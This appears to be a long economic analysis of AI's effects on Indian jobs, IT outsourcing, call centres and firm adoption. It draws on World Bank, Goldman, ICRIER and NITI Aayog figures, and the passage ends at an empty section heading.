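*Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), the World Bank's study of South Asia, where India has most of the workers, covered farming too. The researchers scored 583 occupations for exposure to AI, based on the abilities each job requires. They also scored them for complementarity, which is how far people are likely to remain essential because the job involves responsibility, expert judgement or dealing with others face to face. They classed occupations in the top half for exposure as exposed, and those also in the top half for complementarity as complementary. They then used labour force surveys to count the people in each group.

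Only 22% of South Asian jobs were exposed to AI. About 15% of all jobs were exposed and complementary, such as those of doctors, teachers and lawyers. The other 7%, including those of secretaries and call-centre agents, were exposed with low complementarity, and so at risk of automation. The at-risk share was 15% in other developing countries. Within South Asia, India had the highest proportion of exposed jobs that were complementary.

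Goldman and the World Bank roughly agree on how many Indian jobs AI threatens, but not on how many it will help. Goldman's percentages cover only non-farm jobs, and farming employs a little under half of India's workers. The 8–12% of non-farm jobs that Goldman considers threatened is therefore roughly 4–7% of all jobs, close to the World Bank's 7%. The 42–48% that it expects AI to help is roughly 23–26% of all jobs, well above the World Bank's 15%. IANS's *Nearly half of India’s workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* (2026) reports that Goldman estimates AI will add 0.4 to 0.8 points to annual productivity growth. The gain may be this small because Goldman seems to count a job as helped when AI can do even a modest part of it, which would include many people who save an hour or two of paperwork a week.

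The World Bank's method also has weaknesses. It classes half of all occupations as exposed by definition, however capable AI becomes, so the 22% figure reflects a ranking of occupations more than a forecast. The researchers acknowledged that their scores come from descriptions of work in rich countries, and that they probably understate both exposure and productivity gains because AI is advancing fast.

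### Entry-level and experienced workers

The same study looked at how hiring had already changed, using 28 million online job listings from 2020 to 2025 supplied by Lightcast, a labour market research company. The researchers compared occupations before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using a method called difference in differences. If listings for secretaries fell by 15% after the release while listings for machine operators rose by 5%, the method would attribute the gap of about 20 points to AI, assuming the two would otherwise have moved together. The researchers also adjusted for each occupation's usual number of listings and for anything that affected all occupations in the same month.

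Researchers estimated that generative AI had cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that were most exposed to AI and least complementary to it. Listings did not fall for exposed jobs that were highly complementary to AI. *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, a World Bank summary by one of the researchers, gives lawyers, teachers and architects as examples of occupations where listings kept pace with those for less exposed work.

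The slowdown was greatest for entry-level and middle-skilled workers. Franziska Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, summarised the results in *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026) as "productivity gains for experienced workers and hiring losses for entry-level workers". The evidence for the hiring losses is stronger because it comes from job listings, whereas the productivity gains are predicted from the complementarity scores. The study did not measure how much experienced workers produced.

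The hiring result is less certain than it looks, mainly because of its timing. Listings for exposed jobs fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Technology companies worldwide were also cutting back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. Adjusting for the month only removes the effect of a slump if it hits every occupation equally, and this one may have hit programmers harder than machine operators. The steady demand for lawyers and architects is some evidence that AI was responsible, though those professions hadn't gone through the same boom.

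Job listings are also an imperfect measure of employment. Lightcast's data lean towards white-collar posts in Indian cities, and companies can fill vacancies through universities or personal contacts without advertising online. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues measured employment directly in an American study. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed workers of the same age, after accounting for changes at each company. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) cite this in *Disruption without Dividend?*, an International Labour Organization working paper, as early evidence that AI's effects are visible in the labour market. The American result makes the World Bank's finding on young workers more believable, though American employers may behave differently from Indian ones.

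If companies are adjusting by not hiring, replacement will be easy to miss. In the example, the 17 people who leave could instead be 17 graduates who never get an offer. The company announces no layoffs, and its existing staff keep their jobs and become more productive, so anyone looking only at the company would think AI was helping workers. The company may also run short of experienced staff later, since people gain experience by first doing entry-level work.

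When Business Standard asked Orlik about youth unemployment and protests in South Asia, he recalled stories from his years in China of jobless graduates living in car parks and underground shopping malls. He still saw a large number of young graduates as more a source of potential than of problems, provided governments help them play a constructive part in the economy. The World Bank's results suggest that AI could make this harder. After adjusting for complementarity, its researchers found that exposure to AI was highest among workers aged 21 to 25, because young people tend to do the more routine parts of office work.

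### How easily Indian workers can change jobs

Replacing workers with AI will not raise GDP much unless those workers can move to other productive jobs, and South Asia has few such jobs. About 90% of the region's workers are informal, according to the World Bank, as are 79% of those outside farming. Informal workers generally lack an employment contract or social insurance, and many work for themselves or in very small businesses with low productivity.

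The World Bank classed 60% of formal workers as exposed to AI, against 17% of informal workers. Formal jobs are relatively well paid but few, so a worker who loses one will find that most of the jobs around her are informal.

The World Bank's figures give a rough estimate of what that could cost her. The 7% of jobs at risk account for about 14% of the region's labour earnings, while the 78% with low exposure account for 58%. The average job at risk therefore pays about 2.7 times as much as the average job with low exposure, and a worker who moved from the first to the second would lose more than 60% of her pay. In the example, her pay would fall from 60 to about 22, which is lower than the 30 in the table.

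This probably overstates the loss of pay for most people. Office workers have more education than the average worker and would often earn more than others in the same new job. The low-exposure group also includes farm labourers, and few laid-off office workers in Bengaluru will take up farming. But a job change that cut pay by even half as much would be hard to describe as a move to a higher-value role.

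*India's Jobs in Transition*, a study published by Ashoka University's public policy centre, found that low-skill manual jobs had recently grown enormously and high-skill jobs more modestly, while medium-skill jobs had hardly grown. Goldman's projected gains in physical work would continue this pattern. A graduate who lost a routine office job would have to compete with more experienced people for a professional post or take work that makes little use of the degree.

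Competition for good jobs will also increase. According to the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026), around 280 million people in South Asia will reach working age over the next decade. Many will want the same office jobs as the workers AI displaces. India also still has many farm workers, and moving such workers into more productive jobs has long been one of the main ways developing countries raise output per worker. AI could slow that process if former office workers take some of the jobs in shops, transport and construction that people leaving farms would otherwise have filled.

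To make moving easier, the World Bank recommends that governments improve transport and housing markets, so that people can go where the work is, and reduce obstacles to the growth of companies. It describes the evidence on retraining as mixed. Social protection reaches only 43% of South Asians, so many people who lose a job can't afford to spend six months looking for a suitable one and will take the first they can get. That is bad for them and for GDP, since a trained bookkeeper who drives a taxi, for example, produces less than she could.

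### Is augmentation the more likely outcome?

The best support for Orlik's optimism about augmentation is that AI seems likely to help many more Indian workers than it threatens. Goldman puts the ratio at roughly four to one, and the World Bank puts it at two to one for South Asia. In its latest global estimates, reported in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank says AI could substantially raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and puts 4.5% at risk. The shares in rich countries are much closer together, at 18.7% and 14.2%.

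Low wages should also protect Indian workers from being replaced. An Indian company saves much less by replacing a clerk than an American one, so the cost of reorganising the work is harder to recover. This protection will weaken as AI agents become cheaper and require less reorganisation.

The strongest case against this optimism is that it treats all jobs as equally valuable. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that office jobs make up a disproportionate share of the good skilled jobs in poorer countries. Clerical work gave many people in today's rich countries a route to a career, and helped women in particular to enter paid work. If AI does that work before India has created many more such jobs, the route may close early. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 similarly warned that AI could threaten call-centre jobs and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services, and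 so cut off a path into the middle class, according to IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026).

Sengupta would presumably reply that AI also creates work, and that the pace of change matters more than the total amount. He told Bloomberg in August that if companies introduce AI gradually, the productivity gains could outweigh the job losses over five years. None of the exposure studies counts occupations that don't exist yet, so they probably underestimate how many jobs displaced workers could move into. But the new occupations would need to pay well and be open to people without years of experience, and there is little evidence so far on whether they will.

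Gmyrek and colleagues also argue that the losses could arrive before the gains. In poorer countries, people whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access already, so employers can replace them quickly, while many of those AI could help are offline. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, people without internet access hold about 67 million of the 442 million jobs that AI could augment.

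This argument is weaker for India than for Mali. The 67 million jobs are only 15% of the total, and the researchers measured or predicted whether people have internet access in general, not at work specifically. A shopkeeper with a cheap phone may count as connected but have no useful AI tool for running the shop, and a clerk without internet at home may use AI all day at the office.

The same paper found that workers in developing countries do noticeably fewer analytical tasks than people in the same occupations in rich countries, so standard exposure scores overstate how much AI can change their work. This makes both mass replacement in the near future and large gains from augmentation less likely. If an Indian accountant spends more of the day on routine paperwork than a German one, AI designed for financial analysis will help her less.

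AI will probably help more Indian workers than it replaces over the next few years, but those it replaces will tend to have better-paid jobs and will have trouble finding others as good. If Goldman's 8–12% of non-farm jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, the losses would be about 1% a year, which a fast-growing economy might absorb. Over three years, they would be about 3–4% a year, with a large share in clerical and professional work.

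## What is AI doing to India's IT services and outsourcing?

India's IT services and outsourcing firms sell mostly to foreign clients, so AI can make their workers more productive and still leave India with less income. If an American bank pays less for its software, the saving goes to America, whereas it would stay in India if the client were an Indian bank.

The industry is big enough for changes in it to affect national growth. In September 2026, Deepali Bhargava, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, put India's software services exports at about 5.2% of GDP, up from 3.3% before the pandemic, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). These exports earn about $205 billion a year and support about 5.8 million workers, or roughly $35,000 per worker. Exports of other business services, such as accounting, engineering and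 research, add another 3.3% of GDP.

### How the firms make money

For thirty years, Indian firms have sold their engineers' time to American and European companies for less than those companies would pay at home. The largest firms, including Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, staff their projects as pyramids, with a few architects and project managers above many young programmers, according to Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "AI is a bet on India and against Indian software outsourcing". The firms traditionally bill clients for the number of engineers and the hours they work, so they earn more by adding people and gain little by finishing early.

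Business process outsourcing (BPO) firms do the same with call-centre agents, payroll clerks and bookkeepers.

AI is most useful for the work that junior staff do. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, by the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the industry association Nasscom, reports BCG's observations from more than 35 pilot projects. Generative AI raised productivity by 15–25% in coding, documentation and testing, but by no more than 10% in working out what the client needs and in deploying finished software. The overall gain in software development was 10–20%, but it could reach 50–60% for a simple application, such as a custom dashboard that used to take a team six to eight weeks.

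The roadmap singles out two jobs as especially vulnerable: the junior tester, who designs and runs checks on new software, and the first-line support agent, who sets up accounts and passes on harder problems. According to the roadmap, AI could already replace the support agent entirely. That assessment was based on the tools of 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

### How higher productivity can lower export revenue

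Bloomberg Economics warned that automation weakens the advantage of cheap labour. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs $1 million of labour in America or $300,000 in India, so outsourcing saves the client $700,000. If AI cuts the hours by 80%, the project costs $200,000 in America and $60,000 in India. The saving falls to $140,000, and some clients will decide that this is too little to justify managing a team on the other side of the world.

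What India earns also depends on how much work clients order and what they pay for it. In the next example, a client orders 100 units of work a year, each of which takes one engineer and costs $40,000. AI then lets each engineer do 25% more.

| What the client does | Units of work | Price per unit | Engineers needed | Export revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $40,000 | 100 | $4.0 million |
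| Orders the same and pays the old price | 100 | $40,000 | 80 | $4.0 million |
| Orders the same and pays only for the engineers needed | 100 | $32,000 | 80 | $3.2 million |
| Orders 25% more at the lower price | 125 | $32,000 | 100 | $4.0 million |
| Orders 50% more at the lower price | 150 | $32,000 | 120 | $4.8 million |
| Takes back 30% of the work and pays the lower price for the rest | 70 | $32,000 | 56 | $2.2 million |

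In every row after the first, engineers are 25% more productive, but revenue ranges from 20% higher to 44% lower. In the rows where the client pays the lower price, each engineer brings in $40,000, the same as before AI. When the Indian firm bills by headcount, the client gets the whole gain, and the firm benefits only if the client orders at least 25% more work.

The other way to benefit is to do more valuable work. If the 20 spare engineers in the third row moved to a project that paid $60,000 for each of them, revenue would be $4.4 million, 10% more than before AI. Bloomberg Economics also described this move up the value chain, which requires a client who wants the new project and engineers who can do it.

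Price cuts and lost work affect GDP differently. Growth figures are adjusted for prices, so if a client pays 20% less for the same software, real GDP should stay the same, even though India earns fewer dollars and can buy fewer imports. But the price of a software project is hard to measure, and statisticians may mistake a price cut for a fall in output. When a client takes work back, India produces less. Software exports are 5.2% of GDP, so losing a fifth of them could reduce GDP by up to about 1%. Spread over five years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, half of the 0.4 points at the low end of Bloomberg's range.

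### Exports are still growing

Clients have so far bought more software services from India. For its annual *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025), the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, contacted 6,766 companies about 2024–25, and the 2,206 that replied accounted for about 90% of these exports. Exports grew by 7.3% that year, according to FinTech BizNews' *Exports Of Software Services By Indian Companies Up By 7.3%* (2025), and by 8.2%, to $221.4 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to Huxiu.

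IT services produced nearly all of the increase, growing by 12% to $147 billion. Engineering services grew from $10.8 billion to $12 billion, while BPO hardly grew. Sales to the United States rose by about 11%, faster than sales elsewhere, even though American companies have been among the quickest to buy AI tools.

Bhargava called fears of disruption premature. She found that India's digitally delivered services exports had grown 45% since 2022, compared with 32% worldwide. Growth was shifting from data entry, document checking and customer support to analytics, software development and engineering design. This is fairly good evidence that AI hasn't yet reduced foreign demand for Indian software work.

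The export figures are weaker evidence about the next few years, because large outsourcing contracts often run for several years and revenue in early 2026 partly reflects what clients agreed to before AI agents worked well. Investors were much more pessimistic than the export figures would suggest. By mid-September 2026, the Nifty IT index of Indian technology shares had fallen by about 21% since the start of the year, more than twice as much as the wider market. Huxiu reported that clients were demanding lower prices and shorter contracts from TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, and were taking some work back with the help of AI.

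The firms are changing how they charge. TCS has tied 80% of its business services contracts to results instead of hours. If it needs fewer engineers to deliver the same result, it keeps the saving (as in the second row of the table), at least until the client renegotiates or a rival undercuts it. Some smaller firms are growing much faster than the largest firms by packaging their work as AI agents that they can resell to other clients. One of them, Coforge, increased its revenue by about a third.

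Work that a client takes back may also stay in India. Many multinationals run global capability centres there, where their own employees write software, analyse data and do research for the parent company. These centres earn about $100 billion a year and employ 2.36 million people. If a bank cancels a contract with Infosys and hires engineers for its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys loses revenue, but there is little harm to India's GDP.

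Indian firms will find it harder to move into higher-value work in software products than in services. India has about 20% of the world market for technology services but only 1–3% of the market for software sold by subscription. A firm that owns a product can sell it to many more customers without hiring many more engineers, while a firm that only installs other companies' AI has to share the income with them.

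### Slower hiring at IT firms

Export revenue can rise while firms hire fewer people. The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi think tank. OpenAI, which sells AI tools to companies like those in the study, supported the work, and the idea for the study came out of discussions with OpenAI staff. ICRIER says it does not accept corporate funding with a mandate outside its research agenda.

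The researchers approached about 6,500 people at IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, and 651 of them, from 620 firms, took part. Of the respondents, 65% said their firm was hiring less because of AI, 24% that it was hiring more and 11% that little had changed. Over half (55%) said entry-level employment at their firm had fallen over the previous two years, while 35% said it had risen. But for mid-level jobs, 42% reported a rise and 25% a fall. Senior employment was unchanged at 82% of firms.

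Mishra and colleagues concluded that total employment was still growing. They relied mainly on the government's labour force survey, because their own questionnaire covered the direction of change in employment, not the number of employees. In the government survey, employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. A 37% rise in two years is surprisingly large given that revenue growth at listed IT firms was slowing, so some of it may be sampling error. The data also stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much of a programmer's work.

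The survey also counts a firm with 50 employees the same as one with 50,000. Among large firms, 60% reported fewer entry-level staff and only 20% reported more, a worse balance than in the full sample. Since large firms employ many more people, the headline figures probably understate the effect on graduates looking for work. The 10% response rate is another weakness, because people whose firms were doing well with AI may have been more willing to respond.

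The researchers were most surprised that demand had risen fastest for the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software analysts and application developers. They explained that programmers produce what the firm sells, so when AI makes them cheaper, the firm can lower its prices and win more orders. When AI speeds up the work of a human resources department, which has nothing to sell, the firm needs fewer people there.

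This explanation is plausible, but Mishra and colleagues acknowledged that firms may instead be using AI most in the work for which demand was already rising fastest. The pattern also covers only 14 occupations and doesn't separate beginners from experienced staff. When the researchers asked which roles the industry was phasing out, 227 answers mentioned data entry and clerical work, 105 manual testing and 95 entry-level programming. Total demand for software developers can therefore rise even if firms want fewer beginners.

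The productivity results are just as open to interpretation. Respondents named 1,928 divisions as the most affected by AI, and in 38% of these the team had shrunk while its output had grown. Based on such results, the researchers described AI as augmenting labour. But firms would also see smaller teams producing more if AI were replacing workers, and the survey didn't follow the people who left.

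Wage data offer some support for the researchers' view. Among roughly 750 IT firms, pay rose from 37% of revenue in 2020–21 to 49% in 2024–25. If AI had been replacing workers on a large scale, this share would normally have fallen. But it would also rise if clients paid lower prices, which would be bad for the firms.

Some of the largest firms have since found that they need fewer people. TCS has cut about 12,200 jobs, and Huxiu reported that AI had freed capacity at Wipro equivalent to 20,000 employees. The TCS cuts equal only about 0.2% of the 5.8 million workers in ING's estimate. Wipro's figure may matter more, because a firm with that much spare capacity can take on a lot of new work before hiring anyone.

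### Call centres and back offices

The outlook for BPO is worse. In their before-and-after comparison of job listings, the World Bank's economists found that hiring for BPO occupations had slowed as employers rapidly adopted AI. Younger workers with upper-middle skills did worst. Ohnsorge described this as job losses accompanied by a surge in exports, which would mean that BPO firms were selling more while recruiting fewer people.

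The evidence for that combination is weaker than it seems. The listings show only slower hiring. The export series on Ohnsorge's slide is labelled computer services, which normally means software, and it ends in mid-2025. BPO exports hardly grew in the following year, so the export surge and the hiring slowdown may have happened largely in different parts of the industry.

Global call-centre employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, an American workforce data firm. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. A decline this steady is unlikely to be a blip, although the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it.

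The global total could fall while India's share of it rises. The Philippines, India's main rival in call centres, is still adding jobs, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, or about $21,000 per worker, compared with $35,000 for Indian software exports. Low-paid service work can evidently survive the first few years of chatbots.

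AI may even be helping to move customer service work abroad. Software can now soften an agent's accent or translate a conversation as it happens, and global customer service companies are moving jobs to India as a result, according to NITI Aayog's roadmap. When eBay began translating its listings with an early AI tool, exports through the site rose 17.5%, Fortune reported. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that the same might now be happening with labour.

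This advantage could be temporary. A client might move its calls from Ohio to Bengaluru because AI has removed the language barrier, then replace the Bengaluru workers with an AI voice agent a few years later. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 describes an Indian BPO firm where AI replaced a skill its customer service workers already had, IANS reported. The same tool might have made less skilled workers better at their jobs, but at this firm it mostly made the workers' existing skill less valuable.

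### NITI Aayog's scenarios for 2031

To show how many jobs might be at stake, NITI Aayog's roadmap counts 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in India in 2023, including those employed outside the technology industry, and 2 to 2.5 million customer service workers.

| | 2023 | 2031, if India does little | 2031, if India acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology workers | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
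| Customer service workers | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

According to the foreword, India could lose 1.5 million technology jobs or create up to 4 million. The 4 million figure appears to be the gap between the two scenarios, since the better one adds only 2 to 2.5 million jobs compared with 2023.

The paper assumes that IT services revenue will grow by 3–9% a year, and that the price clients pay per full-time worker will rise by 5–8% a year as AI and better skills make each worker more valuable. Headcount is revenue divided by revenue per worker, so these two rates largely determine the result. If revenue grows by 3% a year and the price per worker by 6.5%, the workforce shrinks from 7.75 million in 2023 to about 6 million in 2031. If the rates are 9% and 5.5%, it grows to about 10 million.

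Export growth of 8.2% is close to the top of the roadmap's range, which seems to favour the better scenario. But revenue per worker could rise much faster than the roadmap projects, because it bases its view of AI on productivity gains of 10–20%. If revenue per worker rose by 12% a year and total revenue by 9%, the number of workers would fall to about 6.2 million. India's software industry could then be booming but employ almost as few people as in the roadmap's bad scenario.

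NITI Aayog attributes the difference between its scenarios mainly to policy. It proposes a national AI Talent Mission to teach AI in schools and universities, retrain workers and attract researchers from abroad. Training would probably help, since Mishra and colleagues found that only 4% of firms had trained more than half of their staff in AI. But Indian schools have little control over several of the forces in the roadmap, such as foreign clients' budgets, AI-based competitors in rich countries and multinationals' decisions about where to open offices. The roadmap's contributors also had a stake in the optimistic scenario, because Nasscom represents the industry and the expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree.

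### Augmentation or replacement so far

In software, the record to early 2026 suggests that AI is helping people who already have jobs more than replacing them. Exports grew, demand for experienced developers rose and layoffs were small relative to the workforce. For new graduates, AI looks more like a replacement, since firms are doing more work without recruiting as many of them. It also looks more like a replacement in BPO, where exports have stalled and hiring has slowed, although India may still be winning some work from richer countries.

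The software industry is much larger than BPO, so AI's effect on GDP has probably been positive so far. Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's warned that AI could displace workers in countries that depend on IT services and BPO. Moody's added that the impact on India was not yet clearly visible. Orlik told Business Standard only that India's large IT industry "could eventually benefit" from AI.

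Nearly all of this evidence predates the strongest coding agents. The ICRIER interviews ended in January 2026, and the export figures stop in March. A client who signed a three-year contract in 2024 will negotiate the next one in 2027, knowing that an agent can do in an afternoon work that the old contract priced as several days of a junior programmer's time. Unless clients order far more software, many Indian firms will have to accept less money for the same work.

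## How fast can AI spread through India's economy?

Orlik told Business Standard that the gains would take three to five years because companies first have to build AI into their processes and software. Some gains could come sooner. For example, if a chatbot helped staff at a hypothetical insurance company draft letters, and saved each of them ten minutes in an eight-hour day, the company could be settling about 2% more claims within weeks.

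The company would gain far more by letting an AI agent settle every simple claim. If simple claims take up a quarter of staff time, the same staff could then settle a third more claims in total. But first the company has to scan its paper files, connect the agent to its payment system, decide who is responsible for wrong decisions and retrain people. If ten of the staff work on this for two years, the company settles only about 90,000 claims in each of those years, just when it is spending the most on AI. It makes up the shortfall during the third year. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

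A survey that records only whether a company uses AI would count a company using a chatbot the same as one using an agent. The share of firms using AI can therefore rise quickly while national output hardly changes.

### How many Indian firms use AI

The best figures come from the World Bank, whose contractor interviewed 1,355 Indian firms by telephone in March and April 2026 (World Bank, 2026). In October, the World Bank reported that 23.4% of formal Indian firms used some form of AI, compared with 42.7% in the United States. The American sample had only 392 firms, but the 19-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

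The gap is wider when measured by how seriously firms use AI. The table adds two measures from Free Press Journal's *World Bank Raises India GDP Growth Forecast To 7.1% For FY27*. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) explains that the adoption index reflects whether firms buy AI software, use advanced applications and put AI into their core operations.

| Measure | India | United States | India relative to the US |
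|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI | 23.4% | 42.7% | 55% |
| World Bank's AI Adoption Index | 0.27 | 0.85 | 32% |
| Firms paying for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% | 23.1% | 15% |

Only about one in seven Indian firms that use AI pays for it, compared with more than half in the United States. A free chatbot is good enough for drafting letters, but a company that wants AI built into its accounts or claims system will usually have to pay. Payment is an imperfect measure of how deeply a firm uses AI, since a firm with capable engineers can run an open model on its own computers. Even so, most Indian use of AI in spring 2026 was probably closer to drafting letters than to processing claims.

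The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* combines the Indian survey with similar ones in Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average across the six countries, 10% of firms used AI agents or had automated a process with AI, compared with 24% in the United States. The figures were 8% and 14% among firms with 5 to 19 workers, and 14% and 42% among larger firms. The gap with the United States is much wider among the larger firms, which have more processes to redesign, although small firms are often blamed for slow adoption in poorer countries. India's large firms may be ahead of the six-country average because the country has so many software engineers.

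Simple use of AI has spread very fast among Indian firms. Free Press Journal reports that adoption was close to zero in mid-2024. If the share of firms using AI kept rising at the same pace, it would reach the current American level in the second half of 2027. That would raise output a little. The World Bank cites a study of 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. If another 20% of India's formal firms started using AI over two years and gained as much, productivity across all formal firms would rise by about 0.8%. This would add 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth for two years, and the boost would then end unless firms began using AI more deeply.

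Nearly three-quarters of Indian firms told the World Bank that they expected no productivity gain, or a negligible one, from faster AI development over the next three years, while about 8% expected a gain of 20% or more. But a few heavy users could produce most of the national gain. If the 8% are right, are of average size and gain exactly 20%, and no other firm gains anything, average productivity still rises by 1.6% in three years, or about 0.5 percentage points a year. The bigger worry is that firms that expect no gain may not invest in AI.

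Surveys by consultancies suggest much wider use of AI. Nation Thailand's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* reports a 2025 Boston Consulting Group survey in which 92% of Indian workers used AI regularly at work. That can't be true of the whole workforce, because nearly half of it works on farms. In Deloitte's *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at scale AI adoption* (2026), 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use of AI, compared with about 28% worldwide. Both consultancies sell advice on AI, and their respondents probably worked mainly in large, modern offices. India may well have low adoption overall even if its office workers are among the world's keenest users. A 2025 report from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute ranked India 64th in the world, according to Policy Circle's *India faces AI democratisation challenge as economic growth slows*.

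### Small businesses and farms

The World Bank survey covers registered firms with at least five employees, in industries such as manufacturing, construction, retail, transport and software. It leaves out farms, banks, schools, hospitals and the informal economy, where Policy Circle estimates that about 490 million Indians work. In countries at India's income level or below, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. AI might advise a self-employed tailor on prices or write her advertisements, but she can't reorganise a whole department around it, as an insurer could with its claims department.

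Access to a chatbot may not be enough for such businesses. In a Kenyan trial, an AI mentor helped small businesses that were already doing well, but struggling ones did worse with it. Owners of the struggling businesses tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit them, while the stronger performers questioned the chatbot until they got something useful. If the same happened in India, wider use would raise average output by less than the stronger performers' results suggest.

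Gains in the informal economy, such as among street traders and small workshops, would also be hard to see and could go unmeasured for years. In February 2026, Indian statisticians cut their estimates of GDP in recent years by 3–4%, mainly because they had reassessed the informal economy, according to the World Bank's *India Development Update*. That revision is about as large as the boost to GDP if AI added 0.9 percentage points a year, Bloomberg's highest estimate, for four years.

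Farming also limits the spread of AI, because so much farm work is physical. Business Today's *Around 75% of firms in India are still not using artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a World Bank estimate that only 14% of Indian workers have jobs that AI can complement. That share could grow as AI becomes useful in more occupations, but with today's jobs and tools, even perfect adoption would change little about most people's daily work.

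### Electricity, computing power and skills

Electricity is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The World Bank finds that South Asia's power grids are now more reliable than the average for developing economies, though still less reliable than those of rich countries. Broadband is weaker, with speeds in the region below the developing-country average. A slow connection can carry a chatbot's text, but it is a problem for a factory that wants to send live video of its production line to an AI model. In the Indian survey, 72% of firms said better digital infrastructure would encourage them to use more AI.

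A shortage of computing power holds back Indian companies that develop AI more than those that use it, because an office in Pune can use a model running in Singapore or Virginia. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual economic survey, distinguishes between AI tools, which can spread widely, and the most advanced models, which only a few firms have the money, chips and energy to train. Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, advised India to spread existing applications across the economy and invest only selectively in advanced models (Webindia123, *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications*, 2026). This approach risks making Indian firms dependent on foreign suppliers, who could raise prices or withdraw access.

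Moody's is more worried about computing power. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Boost Productivity With Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that Moody's thinks poor access to computing, digital infrastructure and skills could increasingly decide how much most emerging markets gain from AI. Skills look like the hardest of the three for India to improve quickly. In the World Bank survey, 55% of firms said better higher education would encourage them to adopt AI. But a student who starts a degree in 2027 won't graduate until about 2030, near the middle of the period in which Orlik expects the gains.

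Across the six developing countries, firms with above-average management practices, such as setting targets and tracking results, were also about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms in the same country and industry. Good management may lead firms to adopt AI, or successful firms may simply have both. If management is the cause, some remedies are cheap. In one international trial, start-ups that learned how other companies had succeeded with AI adopted it 44% more often, and their revenues almost doubled. An established textile mill would probably gain less from the same lesson, because start-ups can change direction more easily.

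Language is another barrier, because developers train AI models mostly on text in a few major languages. The Indian government has chosen Sarvam AI to build domestic models. IANS reports that one of them will have 105 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Speech applications may help even more than better text ones, because people who can't read can use them over an ordinary phone call.

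### Capital and data centres

Orlik warned that America's AI boom was drawing capital away from countries like India. Figures in the World Bank's update are consistent with this. From April 2025 to January 2026, India's net inflow of foreign direct investment was about $1.7 billion, down from $2.2 billion a year earlier, while foreign investors withdrew a net $6.2 billion from Indian shares and bonds. The World Bank did not single out AI, and attributed the withdrawals partly to investors moving money to advanced economies and partly to uncertainty about trade policy.

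The rupee averaged about 85 to the dollar in the year to March 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had fallen to about 95, partly because of war in the Middle East. This makes AI more expensive for Indian firms. A $20 monthly subscription rose from about 1,700 rupees to about 1,900.

Money for AI itself is less scarce. Private investment in Indian AI rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025, according to Basu, though that is only about 0.1% of GDP. Companies have also announced more than $250 billion of investment in Indian data centres. A small manufacturer trying to borrow for new software is unlikely to benefit from either.

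The data centres will add little to GDP by themselves. IANS's *Data centre boom to add 0.13 pc to India's GDP* (2026) reports Moody's estimate that their direct contribution will settle at about 0.13% of GDP by 2030. One reason is that imported equipment doesn't count towards India's GDP. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $600 million on imported chips and equipment, at most $400 million is Indian output. Another reason is that a finished data centre needs few workers. Moody's expects the industry to account for only about 0.02% of industrial employment once the centres are running.

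Like the gain from trade agreements, the 0.13% is a one-off rise in the level of GDP. An extra 0.4 points of growth a year, the bottom of Bloomberg's range, would make GDP about 2% larger after five years, roughly fifteen times the 0.13% gain. Gains on that scale have to come from the firms that use AI. If a hospital treats more patients because AI reads its X-rays, India gets the extra treatment wherever the computers are. A data centre in Mumbai that serves only foreign customers earns export income but doesn't help the hospital treat more patients.

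Moody's similarly said the longer-term benefits would depend on wider use of cloud computing, more local suppliers and growth in digital exports. It expected the data centres to use less than 5% of India's electricity in 2030, so it did not expect them to cause a national power shortage. But it said power lines to the main clusters had to be ready on time.

### What could make AI spread faster

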